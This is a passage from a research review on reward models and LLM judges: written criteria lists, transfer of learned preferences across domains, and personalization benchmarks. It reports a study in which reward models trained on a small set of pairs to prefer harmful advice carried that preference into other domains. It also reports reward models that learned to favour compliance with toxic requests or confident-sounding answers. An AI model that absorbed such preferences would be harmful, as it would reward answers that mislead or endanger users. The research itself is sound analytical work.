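The Llama-based reward model is another Skywork model, and its name suggests it was trained on 40 million pairs. It had a higher average than any judge with a list, including Qwen3-235B at 89.3%. The list closed only 2.4 points of the 31.5-point gap between the Llama judge and this reward model. If 70 pairs had been enough to capture most of what the reward model learned from millions, the list should have helped much more. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the list multiplies a judge's ability but does not replace it.

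The exact content of the list also seems to matter less than having some guidance. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.45% with a list from Inverse Constitutional AI and 84.60% with one from Auto-Rubric. Auto-Rubric was 2.7 points ahead with Qwen3-32B and one point behind with Qwen3-14B. A general judging prompt, written by hand for Arena-Hard, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.6 points to 78.93% without using the 70 pairs. Auto-Rubric raised it by 6.5 points. With Qwen3-32B, the handwritten prompt did better than Auto-Rubric's list on this benchmark (83.22% against 82.27%), but Auto-Rubric's list had the better average over all four benchmarks.

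The list most likely helps by prompting the judge to use knowledge it already has. Qwen3-32B improved by 8.8 points on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy, yet the list contains no facts about the subjects of the queries. It contains instructions such as verifying names, numbers and dates, and the judge has to know whether those details are right.

Roy and colleagues also tested several methods on judgments left out of the learning process, using four datasets and averaging the results over three judges. Criteria from Auto-Rubric gave an accuracy of 68.7%, and those from Inverse Constitutional AI gave 67.5%. Criteria that a language model wrote from a description of the task, without seeing any preferences, gave 68.2%. In this run, Auto-Rubric produced 20 criteria per dataset. On UltraFeedback, each criterion applied to an average of only 3% of queries, so the average query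 had fewer than one applicable criterion. The judge must therefore have decided many comparisons with little help from the list.

Written lists can still get more out of a capable judge, and people can inspect them for bias. They may also give the judge information about preferences that differ from its own. Findeis and colleagues learned separate constitutions for two groups in PRISM, one of which seemed to prefer concise answers and the other more detailed ones. Each constitution helped the judge predict its own group's choices but did not transfer well to the other group. However, the groups supplied only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs they had used to learn it. To measure what a list adds about a group's preferences, a stronger test would collect new judgments from that group and compare how well the judge predicts them using the group's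 own list, the other group's list, and a general prompt.

### Varied criteria can conflict

Criteria in a varied list can still conflict. The coding rate depends on how similar the criteria are in meaning, not on whether they favour the same answers. Two criteria whose vectors point in exactly opposite directions have a coding rate of 0.80, the same as two identical criteria. Accuracy and courtesy might count as unrelated and score 1.10, but they conflict whenever the more accurate answer is also the ruder one.

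Like the 21 categories, the list from HelpSteer3 includes both concise wording and sufficient depth as criteria. A few of its checks set priorities, such as putting explicit instructions on format and length before style. But no rule ranks the five headings, so the judge has to decide whether concision or depth matters more.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the way of turning principles into a verdict matters. They used the method of Findeis and colleagues to find 30 principles in each of three datasets, with six language models. For each pair of answers, they had a model record which answer each principle favoured. They compared several ways of reaching a verdict, including two simple rules and an AI judge that reads the whole list. Majority vote counts every applicable principle equally, while priority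 vote uses only the applicable principle with the best record. They also tested an improved version of the principles.

| Method of reaching a verdict | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |

With the original principles, the AI judge and majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs, so the verdict on more than a quarter of pairs depended on how the principles were combined. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the list.

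Making the rule explicit would not guarantee consistency either. Majority vote can produce cycles because it is a form of tallying, and priority vote can produce them when a criterion applies only to large differences. A sum of scores with fixed weights would prevent cycles, but these lists have no weights.

Judges can also interpret the same criterion differently. When two language models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Different lists can also fit the same data about equally well, so a list that predicts judgments well is not necessarily the one people had in mind. On PRISM, principles from DeepSeek V3.1 emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships and reached 65.7% accuracy,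 while those from GPT-4o mini included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice and reached 66.0%.

To improve the principles, Clifford and colleagues discarded weak ones early and rewrote others using examples where they had failed. Many of the new versions contain exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The AI judge and majority vote then agreed on 78% of pairs and became almost equally accurate. However, agreement between different models on which answer a principle favoured barely increased. Exceptions leave less to the judge's discretion, but they make the list longer, and someone has to foresee the kinds of query that need them.

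## Does a preference model learned in one domain hold in others?

When a developer uses a preference model in a domain it wasn't trained on, several things may have changed at once, and some changes do much more damage than others.

### Queries, answers and verdicts

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a sequence of steps. Someone writes a query, a language model usually produces two answers, and a judge picks one. The probability of any record is therefore a product:

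P(query) × P(answers | query) × P(verdict | query, answers)

The bar means "given". The queries change when a developer moves from a legal forum to a cooking forum, and the answers change when a different language model writes them. The verdicts change when judges in the new domain would pick a different winner from the same two answers to the same query.

A preference model estimates only the probability of a verdict given the query and answers. If verdicts depend on the query and answers in the same way everywhere, a model that has learned that relationship correctly will also be right about new queries and answers. Real models learn it imperfectly, so they can make errors in a new domain. A new query may require knowledge the model lacks, new answers may differ in ways the training answers never did, and when no scale fits the verdicts exactly, the scores depend on which pairs judges compare.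 A more capable model or more varied data can reduce these errors.

A change in the verdicts is harder to overcome. Suppose someone asks how to stop a roommate from stealing milk. In one domain, 80% of judges prefer a witty answer to a practical one, and in another, 80% prefer the practical one. A model trained only in the first domain will pick the witty answer and disagree with 80% of the verdicts in the second, however much data it had. A model trained equally on both will give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, which is no use in either domain. To fit both, a model needs the domain, or something else that explains the difference, as an input.

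Whether the verdicts count as having changed therefore depends on the model's inputs. If the model ignores the query and gives accuracy and surprise fixed weights, the judges will appear to have changed their minds between the tenant's question and the joke about landlords.

Real domains rarely differ in only one respect. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) defines domain shift as a difference in style, topic or unstated criteria. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on new datasets in which the queries, the style of the answers and incidental features of the data may all differ, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of these differences.

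### Shared weights with a correction for each domain

In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) measured how much of what predicts preferences is shared across eight domains. Five came from Reddit forums, one from the programming site Stack Overflow, one from a safety dataset and one from UltraFeedback. Votes decided which forum answer won. The winner needed at least 15 upvotes and twice as many as the loser, and the two answers had to be similar in length. GPT-4 judged the UltraFeedback pairs, so the "human" results include one domain judged by an AI.

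A language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, read small batches of pairs of answers from each domain and proposed concepts that might explain the verdicts, such as clarity or, for food, recipe modification. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 624 concepts, and treated a concept as shared if it appeared in at least four domains, as 75 did. For each pair, Gemini then marked each relevant concept +1 if the first answer did better on it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal.

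The model multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the results and applies the logistic function:

P(first answer wins in domain d) = logistic( (b + s_d) · x )

Here x lists the marks, b lists the shared weights, and s_d lists domain d's deviations from those weights. Suppose humor has a shared weight of 0.2 and a deviation of −0.6 for law. If two answers differ only in how funny they are, the model gives the funnier one a 55% chance of winning in an unfamiliar domain but a 40% chance in law.

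Training minimises

Σ_d [ L(b + s_d) + α L(b) ] + λ_b ‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s_d‖₁

L is the same loss as in the Bradley–Terry model, summed over a domain's pairs, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing L(b + s_d) fits the full weights to each domain, while minimizing L(b) trains the shared weights b to predict verdicts without the deviations s_d, as they must in a new domain. The penalties push weights towards zero, so a concept gets a deviation only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

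To test transfer, Calderon and colleagues trained the model on seven domains and used b alone to predict verdicts in the eighth. They repeated this with each domain held out in turn and compared the results with those of simpler models.

| Model | Accuracy in known domains | Accuracy in a held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights plus deviations | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| The same model without the L(b) term | 65.1% | 62.1% |
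| Shared weights only | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Separate weights for each domain | 63.6% | – |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the full model beat chance by 15.5 points in known domains and by 12.9 points, about 83% as much, in held-out ones. The full model also beat separate models in known domains, which suggests that each domain benefited from the others' data.

However, the gaps are small partly because every method scored low. The best competing method, a majority vote over eight differently prompted runs of Gemini-1.5-Flash, reached 66.0%, and two released reward models reached 57.7% and 58.3%. Upvotes depend on timing and luck as well as quality, and this noise shrinks the measured differences between models. If chance decided half the verdicts, a model that predicted the other half perfectly would score 75%, and one that predicted 90% of it correctly would score 70%, so a ten-point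 difference in accuracy on that half would become a five-point difference overall.

The same method predicted AI judges much better. For GPT-4o's verdicts, it was 80.0% accurate in known domains and 79.1% in held-out ones. AI judges may apply steadier standards than forum voters, or they may resemble the language model that marked the concepts.

The averages also hide differences between domains:

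| Domain | Known | Held out | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 63.9% | 64.6% | +0.7 |
| Safety | 61.0% | 60.5% | −0.5 |
| Law | 62.3% | 61.0% | −1.3 |
| Food | 61.2% | 59.1% | −2.1 |
| Travel | 66.1% | 63.4% | −2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6% | 67.9% | −3.7 |
| Software | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| Book and film recommendations | 67.1% | 60.4% | −6.7 |

In recommendations, the gain over chance fell by more than a third. Each domain had only 400 test pairs, so the smaller changes could be noise, and so could the full model's 0.6-point advantage over shared weights in held-out domains.

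The test was also easier than a move to an unknown domain. Gemini had proposed concepts from all eight domains, so the held-out domain had contributed to the concept vocabulary, though not to the weights. Six of the domains took their verdicts from votes, so the kind of judge often stayed the same. Each separate model had only about 350 training pairs, and domain-specific weights might have gained more with more data.

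The weights seem to capture something about people's judgments. AI judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places. The researchers asked two AI judges to settle such cases using four concepts that people weighted more heavily than that judge did. This raised agreement with people on these cases by 4 to 11 points. Using four random concepts raised it by 2 to 5 points.

The preferences captured by the weights may not be worth transferring, though. Human judges favored clarity, authority and confidence but ignored accuracy and factuality, which were among GPT-4o's top concepts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that forum voters reward answers that sound expert because they cannot easily check them. A model that applies this preference to legal advice would transfer well by the test above but still mislead the tenant.

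### Features that change sign

Gemini saw which answer had won before it proposed its concepts. Movva and colleagues avoid this by finding features before they look at any verdicts:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network describes each difference using 32 features, of which only about four may be active for a typical pair, and must then reconstruct the difference from them.
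3. Have a language model name each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. Another model applies the name to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with its actual values.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The features show which preferences a dataset can measure. If the two answers to every query are either both secular or both traditional in outlook, the verdicts don't show which outlook judges prefer, so a model trained on them can't learn that preference and apply it in a domain where outlook matters.

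Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out queries with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Within a single dataset, a short list of features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

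The researchers then had an AI judge look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Direct, concrete answers tended to win throughout, but other features helped in one dataset and hurt in another:

| Feature | Helps an answer win | Makes it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke in place of advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
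| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Calderon and colleagues' deviations could represent these reversals, but only for a domain with judgments of its own.

Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals, often choosing an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that rightly declined. A reward model trained on their choices picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety cases on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the users' verdicts on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The queries and answers were unchanged, so the original verdicts must have caused much of the failure.

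### Different values, different judges or different instructions?

The Reddit and HH-RLHF datasets differ in their queries, answers and instructions, as well as in who judged the answers. Any of these differences could reverse a feature's effect, so the results don't establish that Reddit users value humor and HH-RLHF annotators do not.

In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover diverse values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the query, so the annotators may have disliked answers that strayed from the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers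 to someone who asks how to reduce packaging waste.

Datasets collected with identical instructions may still not be comparable. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, and these answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and these answers differed more in content.

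Judges also disagree within a single dataset. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If another dataset recruited enough people who prefer paragraphs, the overall preference could reverse even if no individual's preference changed.

Instructions probably matter as well. The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF produced very different reward models, though they also contained different conversations.

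These causes are especially hard to separate in data from ordinary chatbot use, because the person who judges the answers also wrote the query. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as confounding, because users' objectives affect both what they ask and which answers they choose. If only people who want frank answers ask risky questions, the data cannot show how cautious people would judge the replies.

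A better experiment would give the same pairs to two groups of judges and vary the instructions within each group. If both groups ranked jokes lower whenever the instructions asked for helpfulness, the instructions would explain the reversal. If the groups disagreed under identical instructions, differences between the judges would explain it. Even then, the same person may upvote a joke on Reddit and want a plain answer from a chatbot, without any change in values. The existing results are strong evidence that preferences depend on the setting but weak evidence that the judges have different values.

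### Features that hide the domain

Even when judges' standards stay the same, a model can fail by learning a cue that works only in the source domain, where its judgments come from. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use a method called DIAL to try to prevent this. DIAL uses judgments from the source domain and unjudged queries and answers from the target domain, where the developer wants to use the model.

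DIAL adds a reward head and a critic to a language model. The reward head scores answers and is trained on the source judgments with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The critic is trained to separate the domains by giving source texts higher numbers than target texts. The language model is then trained to shrink this gap by changing its embeddings, while keeping the information the reward head needs. If this succeeds, the embeddings no longer show which domain a text came from, and the reward head cannot rely on cues specific to the source.

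The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of embeddings into the other. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

where K limits how quickly the score can change from one text to a similar one. DIAL reduces both terms on the right.

The theorem assumes that one true reward function determines the verdicts in both domains. If the target judges reversed every verdict, the distance between the domains could still be zero. With a source error of 10%, the theorem would then limit the target error to 10%, but the actual error would be 90%. The developer could not detect this from unjudged texts, because they contain no verdicts.

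The main experiment fits the assumption unusually well because the preference labels were the same in every language. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English questions and answers from three Reddit forums into Korean, Thai and Chinese, and the original votes still determined which answer won. DIAL raised average accuracy in the new languages from 62.1% to 66.1%. A model trained on judgments in those languages averaged 65.9%, so DIAL recovered essentially all the accuracy lost to translation.

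DIAL also raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% when the source texts were polished and the target texts were ordinary internet posts. Results were weaker when the task itself changed. The researchers trained reward models on fragments of student essays, typically 10 to 100 words long, and tested them on whole essays. DIAL increased the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler method reached 0.562 and training on whole essays reached 0.855. The quality of an essay depends on more than the quality of its fragments, so the source data probably lacked some of what the judges rewarded.

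Hiding the domain does not guarantee that a model will match good answers in one domain with good answers in the other. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the task is to pick the odd item out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target domain. A model could make the two sets of embeddings match and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. They suggest using more varied target data to make such shortcuts harder to learn.

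### Letting context change a feature's meaning

DIAL removes information about the domain, but sometimes a model needs that information to apply a standard correctly. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) study a kitchen robot that may pass close to a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the owner's priorities are the same in both cases and that heat changes how much distance matters for safety. Their method adjusts each raw feature to the context, then combines these calibrated features using fixed weights.

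To simulate people's judgments, they define the calibrated stove distance as 1 when the stove is off. When it is on, with distance φ and heat c both on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

(φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. At a distance of 0.8 and half heat, for example, it gives 3.24 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.74.

Suppose the robot can take three routes and its owner gives calibrated distance and speed a weight of 1 each:

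| Route | Distance | Speed | Total, stove off | Total, half heat | Total, full heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 1.0 | **2.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.70 | **1.44** | 0.94 |
| Wide | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | **1.40** |

As the stove heats up, the best route moves farther from it, even though the weights stay the same. If the fixed weights applied to raw distance, the robot would choose the same route at every temperature.

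We could equally say that the weight on distance depends on the heat. The distinction matters only if heat has the same effect for people with different priorities, because the robot can then learn that effect once and reuse it. Someone in a hurry and someone very cautious may weigh speed against safety differently but still agree that a cold stove is harmless.

The robot learns each calibrated feature, such as keeping a safe distance from the stove, by showing a person two situations and asking which one better respects that feature. Ordinary comparisons then determine the features' weights. In simulations, this method needed about a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as one that learned several tasks together. However, the simulated people followed the structure that the method assumes. The learned features also sometimes still depended on distance from the stove when it was off.

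Twelve people rated features trained on their own answers as matching their preferences better than the raw features did. Seven wanted broadly the same response to stove heat, but the other five each wanted something different. Even the effect of context may therefore need some adjustment for each person.

For language models, the query would correspond to the stove. Under a fixed preference for a suitable tone, a joke could raise an answer's score for one query and lower it for another. This kind of rule could apply to queries from a domain with no judgments, unlike a separate deviation for each domain. But someone has to name the features and teach the model how each depends on the query, and queries vary in far more ways than stoves do.

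### What scaling up improves

A large model trained on enough judgments might learn such dependencies without anyone naming them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* with votes from public forums. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. The table gives its accuracy on the choices of Chatbot Arena users, on answers whose correctness can be checked, and on two general benchmarks.

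| Training source | Arena choices | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange, all topics | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Votes on mathematics predicted Arena users' choices as well as votes on all topics did. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences transfer across domains. Voters on a mathematics forum probably reward answers that are correct, complete and relevant, and these qualities help almost everywhere. General written criteria helped AI judges with code in a similar way. But 62.9% leaves many of the users' choices unexplained, and the result does not show that votes on mathematics can teach a model to judge humor.

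The researchers then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. More training made models of every size better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant content. The largest model improved on all six tests whose questions had correct answers, while the smallest improved on none. More training didn't improve any of the models on subjective tests, and it sometimes increased their errors.

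The difference makes sense if scale mainly makes a model better at applying the standard in its data. Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on who judges it, so the verdict stays the same across domains. On matters of taste, the new judges may use a different standard, which a model can't learn from more Stack Exchange votes.

Wang and colleagues trace part of the conflict to style. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Further training mostly improved the second figure, so the model came to depend less on length. Arena users and GPT-4 still favored longer or more heavily formatted answers, and a model that had stopped favoring such answers disagreed with these judges more often.

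Style can be only part of the explanation. When the researchers adjusted for it, the largest model usually beat the 7-billion-parameter one on subjective tests, but more training still did not help. More training also did not help models predict the verdicts of HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and the adjustment hardly changed those results. Wang and colleagues suspect that other preferences conflict too, but did not identify them. Some of the remaining error may also be noise that no model could predict.

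Training on forum votes first still helped when a model was then trained on other judgments. With about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, starting from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on code and from 64.8% to 66.7% on Arena choices. With 800,000 pairs from another collection, the gains shrank to 1.3 points on code and 0.8 on Arena choices. A shared model therefore seems most useful where judgments are scarce and answers can be right or wrong.

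### Recent tests outside the training domains

*RM-OPD* (2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes text before judging, on a mixture of three specialist domains. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 59.4% to 58.1%. *RM-OPD* attributes the limits of mixed training partly to interference between domains, and instead trains a general model to imitate a specialist model in each domain. This raised accuracy on chat to 61.0%. On creative writing, the new method was 5.3 points better than mixed training at picking the best of several answers, but 2.8 points worse at comparing two. Good judgment in specialist domains seems to add little in other domains, even with a training method designed to combine the specialists.

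Other preferences do transfer, including a preference for harmful answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used 1,000 pairs to train reward models to prefer harmful answers in either medicine or finance, then tested them in eight domains. The model trained on medicine preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs and all home-safety pairs, but in only 55% of pairs about relationships. The model trained on finance preferred the harmful answer in at least 90% of pairs in every domain.

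A likely explanation is that harmful advice in different domains shares a feature that a language model already represents, so training on a small dataset can reverse the model's preference about all such advice. Preferences about recipes or films have no equivalent in law. How far a preference spreads to other domains may therefore depend more on how the model represents it than on whether people in those domains share it.

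Fixed benchmarks can easily miss failures like these because they cover only the queries their designers chose. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of unjudged queries for cases where two reward models disagree strongly. A trusted judge decides these cases, and a Bradley–Terry model uses the results to rank the reward models. The method needs few judgments because it skips cases where the models agree, which would not help rank them. It therefore cannot detect mistakes that all the models share, and such mistakes are a real risk if the models learned from the same forums.

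## Do one person's preferences carry over from one domain to another?

The transfer tests so far pooled many people's judgments, so they could not show whether any one person stays the same between domains. Suppose we estimate how much weight three people put on detail when they compare legal answers, and then imagine two possible results for cooking:

| Person | Law | Cooking, if the average shifts | Cooking, if people switch |
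|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| *Average* | *2* | *0* | *2* |

In the first case, weights learned from the whole group in law would fail in cooking. But Ana is still one point above average, so a model given the cooking average and her legal judgments can predict her cooking preferences exactly. In the second case, the group's weights transfer perfectly, but Ana's legal judgments are a misleading guide to her cooking preferences.

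We can write the weight that person i gives to a quality in domain d as

weight = b + s_d + u_i + v_id

Here b is shared by everyone and s_d is the domain's deviation, as in Calderon and colleagues' model. The personal part has two components: u_i follows the person everywhere, and v_id applies only in that domain. If they vary independently, and v_id varies equally in both domains, the correlation between people's weights in two domains is

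variance of u / (variance of u + variance of v)

A model that gives each person one set of weights for all domains, as low-rank models do, in effect assumes that v is zero.

### How much a general standard misses

Personal weights are useful only if a general reward model misjudges what individuals prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 queries from users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each query, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the list and one that deliberately avoided it. Reward models had to pick the one that met the list without seeing anything about the user.

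Gemini-3-Flash itself was the best judge, scoring between 72.4% and 75.9% in the three domains, compared with 50% for guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes partly overlap with general ones. The pairs may also have been easier than intended. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a judge could sometimes identify the preferred answer from general quality alone.

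General models therefore miss at least a quarter of these individual preferences. The benchmark has only one query per user, so it cannot show whether a user's judgments in other domains would help predict them.

### Personality as a link between domains

Personality is one possible source of u. Someone who likes crowded concerts may also prefer group holidays. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It starts with PrefEval, a benchmark of preferences on 20 topics. Each preference comes with a question and four possible answers, one of which respects the preference. *PACIFIC* labels every preference and answer with a trait, such as high extraversion.

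A language model then had to pick the right answer without being given the preference behind it. It received either no preferences or a few that did not bear directly on the question. The researchers repeated the test on 1,200 new examples that covered the traits more evenly.

| Preferences shown to the model | PrefEval | New examples, Gemma-3-4B | New examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
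| None | 46.25% | 25.75% | 38.00% |
| Five with mixed traits | 67.50% | 29.25% | 61.50% |
| Five from other domains that share the question's trait | 82.50% | 63.00% | 99.25% |
| Those five plus two mismatched ones | 72.92% | 61.75% | 98.00% |

Preferences that shared the trait helped most, but on PrefEval, preferences with mixed traits still raised accuracy by 21 points, more than half of the full gain. They lowered accuracy only when added to matching preferences, and for Gemini the drop was about one point.

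Language models generated the preferences in both datasets, and each "user" is a group of statements with the same trait label, not a real person. In one new example, the user only enjoys concerts from the standing area near the stage, and the right answer to a question about festival tickets is to buy a front-stage pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both to express extraversion. If it also writes an extraverted travel preference, that preference will help predict the festival answer, whether or not real concertgoers travel that way. By building the data this way, the researchers set v in the formula close to zero. Gemini's 99.25% shows that it can recognise a trait in text that it wrote.

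In a small check with human participants, fifteen annotators took a personality test and then considered questions matched to their strongest trait. They preferred the option treated as correct 91% of the time. This is some evidence that traits predict choices, but the check did not compare them with people who have the opposite trait, who might have preferred the same options.

Even with generated users, the right preferences were hard to find without trait labels. Gemma's accuracy was 30.25% when a standard search tool chose preferences similar in meaning to the question. Accuracy rose to 43% when Zhao and colleagues trained the tool to look for a shared trait, but that was well below the 63% Gemma reached with hand-picked preferences.

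### Hiding one area of someone's life

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present JARVIS-Bench in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*. For this benchmark, 42 participants logged meals, work, shopping, entertainment and other events for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences in seven areas of life, plus some that spanned several areas. Language models had to predict those answers.

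With no information about the person, 54 models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With the full log, they averaged 47.2%, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55.0%.

To see how much each area matters, the researchers gave three sizes of GPT-5 two altered versions of the logs. One left out every event from a single area, such as leisure. The other contained only that area's events.

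Removing leisure events lowered accuracy on leisure questions by 12.8 points, the largest loss. The loss was 6.8 points for work and study and 0.7 for daily routine. Leisure events alone raised accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points over the baseline without memory, again the largest effect.

These results do not show which areas informed which others, because each reported effect covers only questions about the area whose events were removed or kept. Zhang and colleagues call leisure the dominant source of transfer, but transfer would mean that leisure events help predict preferences about another area, such as food. The design could measure this, since the models answered questions about every area.

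The figures contain an indirect hint of transfer. Leisure events alone added 20.8 points, but removing them from the full log lowered the score by only 12.8. If the full log was at least as useful for leisure questions as the leisure events alone, the other events must have added at least eight points on their own.

Those eight points may not reflect real consistency, however. A language model wrote about half of the events in each log to fill gaps between the real ones. It worked from a summary of the person's survey answers and planted clues to them, so an invented shopping trip could reveal a leisure preference. The researchers tested four models on the real events alone:

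| Model | No log | Real events only | Real and invented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

For the first three models, real events added 3 to 5 points, and invented events added another 6 to 11. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the invented events make an existing signal denser rather than create one. A longer log might help by itself, but the invented events came from the answers that the models had to predict, so they may have leaked those answers. Participants confirmed that their logs looked plausible, which doesn't rule out leakage.

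### One person's views on three policies

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct check on real people, although it concerns political opinions. It uses interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing density. A language model had to predict whether a given consideration made a person more or less supportive of a policy, and how the person would respond if the policy changed, for example if cameras kept footage for only two days.

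The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when given different information about the person. The last row shows how often 13 participants gave the same answers two weeks later.

| Information | Current views | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| *The same person, two weeks later* | *84.8%* | *85.7%* |

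An interview on the same topic raised the accuracy of predictions about people's current views by 16 points, while an interview on a different topic added almost nothing. For predictions of how people would respond to a change, the different-topic interview provided about a fifth of the same-topic interview's gain. People's answers were fairly consistent over two weeks, so random answering cannot explain the result.

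The test result depends on how well GPT-4o infers preferences as well as on how consistent people are. Always giving the most common answer would have predicted current views correctly 65.8% of the time, which is better than GPT-4o did with the other interview. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, predicted 62.3% of responses on housing from interviews about housing, but only 24.8% from interviews about surveillance. Random guessing averaged about 43% across the topics, and an uninformative interview should have left Qwen near that level, so it was probably drawing false conclusions from the surveillance interviews. A better method might find consistency that these models missed.

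Policy opinions may also carry over less readily than preferences between answers. Someone's concern about privacy has little bearing on how tall they think buildings should be, whereas a dislike of long answers could affect which answers they prefer on both law and cooking. The experiment is good evidence that current models are poor at inferring a person's views on one policy from their views on others, but weaker evidence that people's preferences between answers don't carry over.

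### Summaries that move between models and tasks

Some researchers try to extract what is stable about a person and store it in a reusable form. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model, AlignXplore+, to read a record of someone's choices and summarize the person's preferences in ordinary language. A second model reads only the summary and predicts the next choice. Training rewards AlignXplore+ according to the probability that the second model assigns to the person's actual choice. It also rewards early summaries that remain useful after the person has made more choices.

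Different models can use AlignXplore+'s summaries to predict people's choices. GPT-OSS-20B predicted choices of news and books with 80.4% accuracy using these summaries, compared with 76.6% using summaries from Qwen3-8B, the model on which AlignXplore+ is based. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 77.2% with AlignXplore+'s summaries and 74.2% with Qwen3-8B's.

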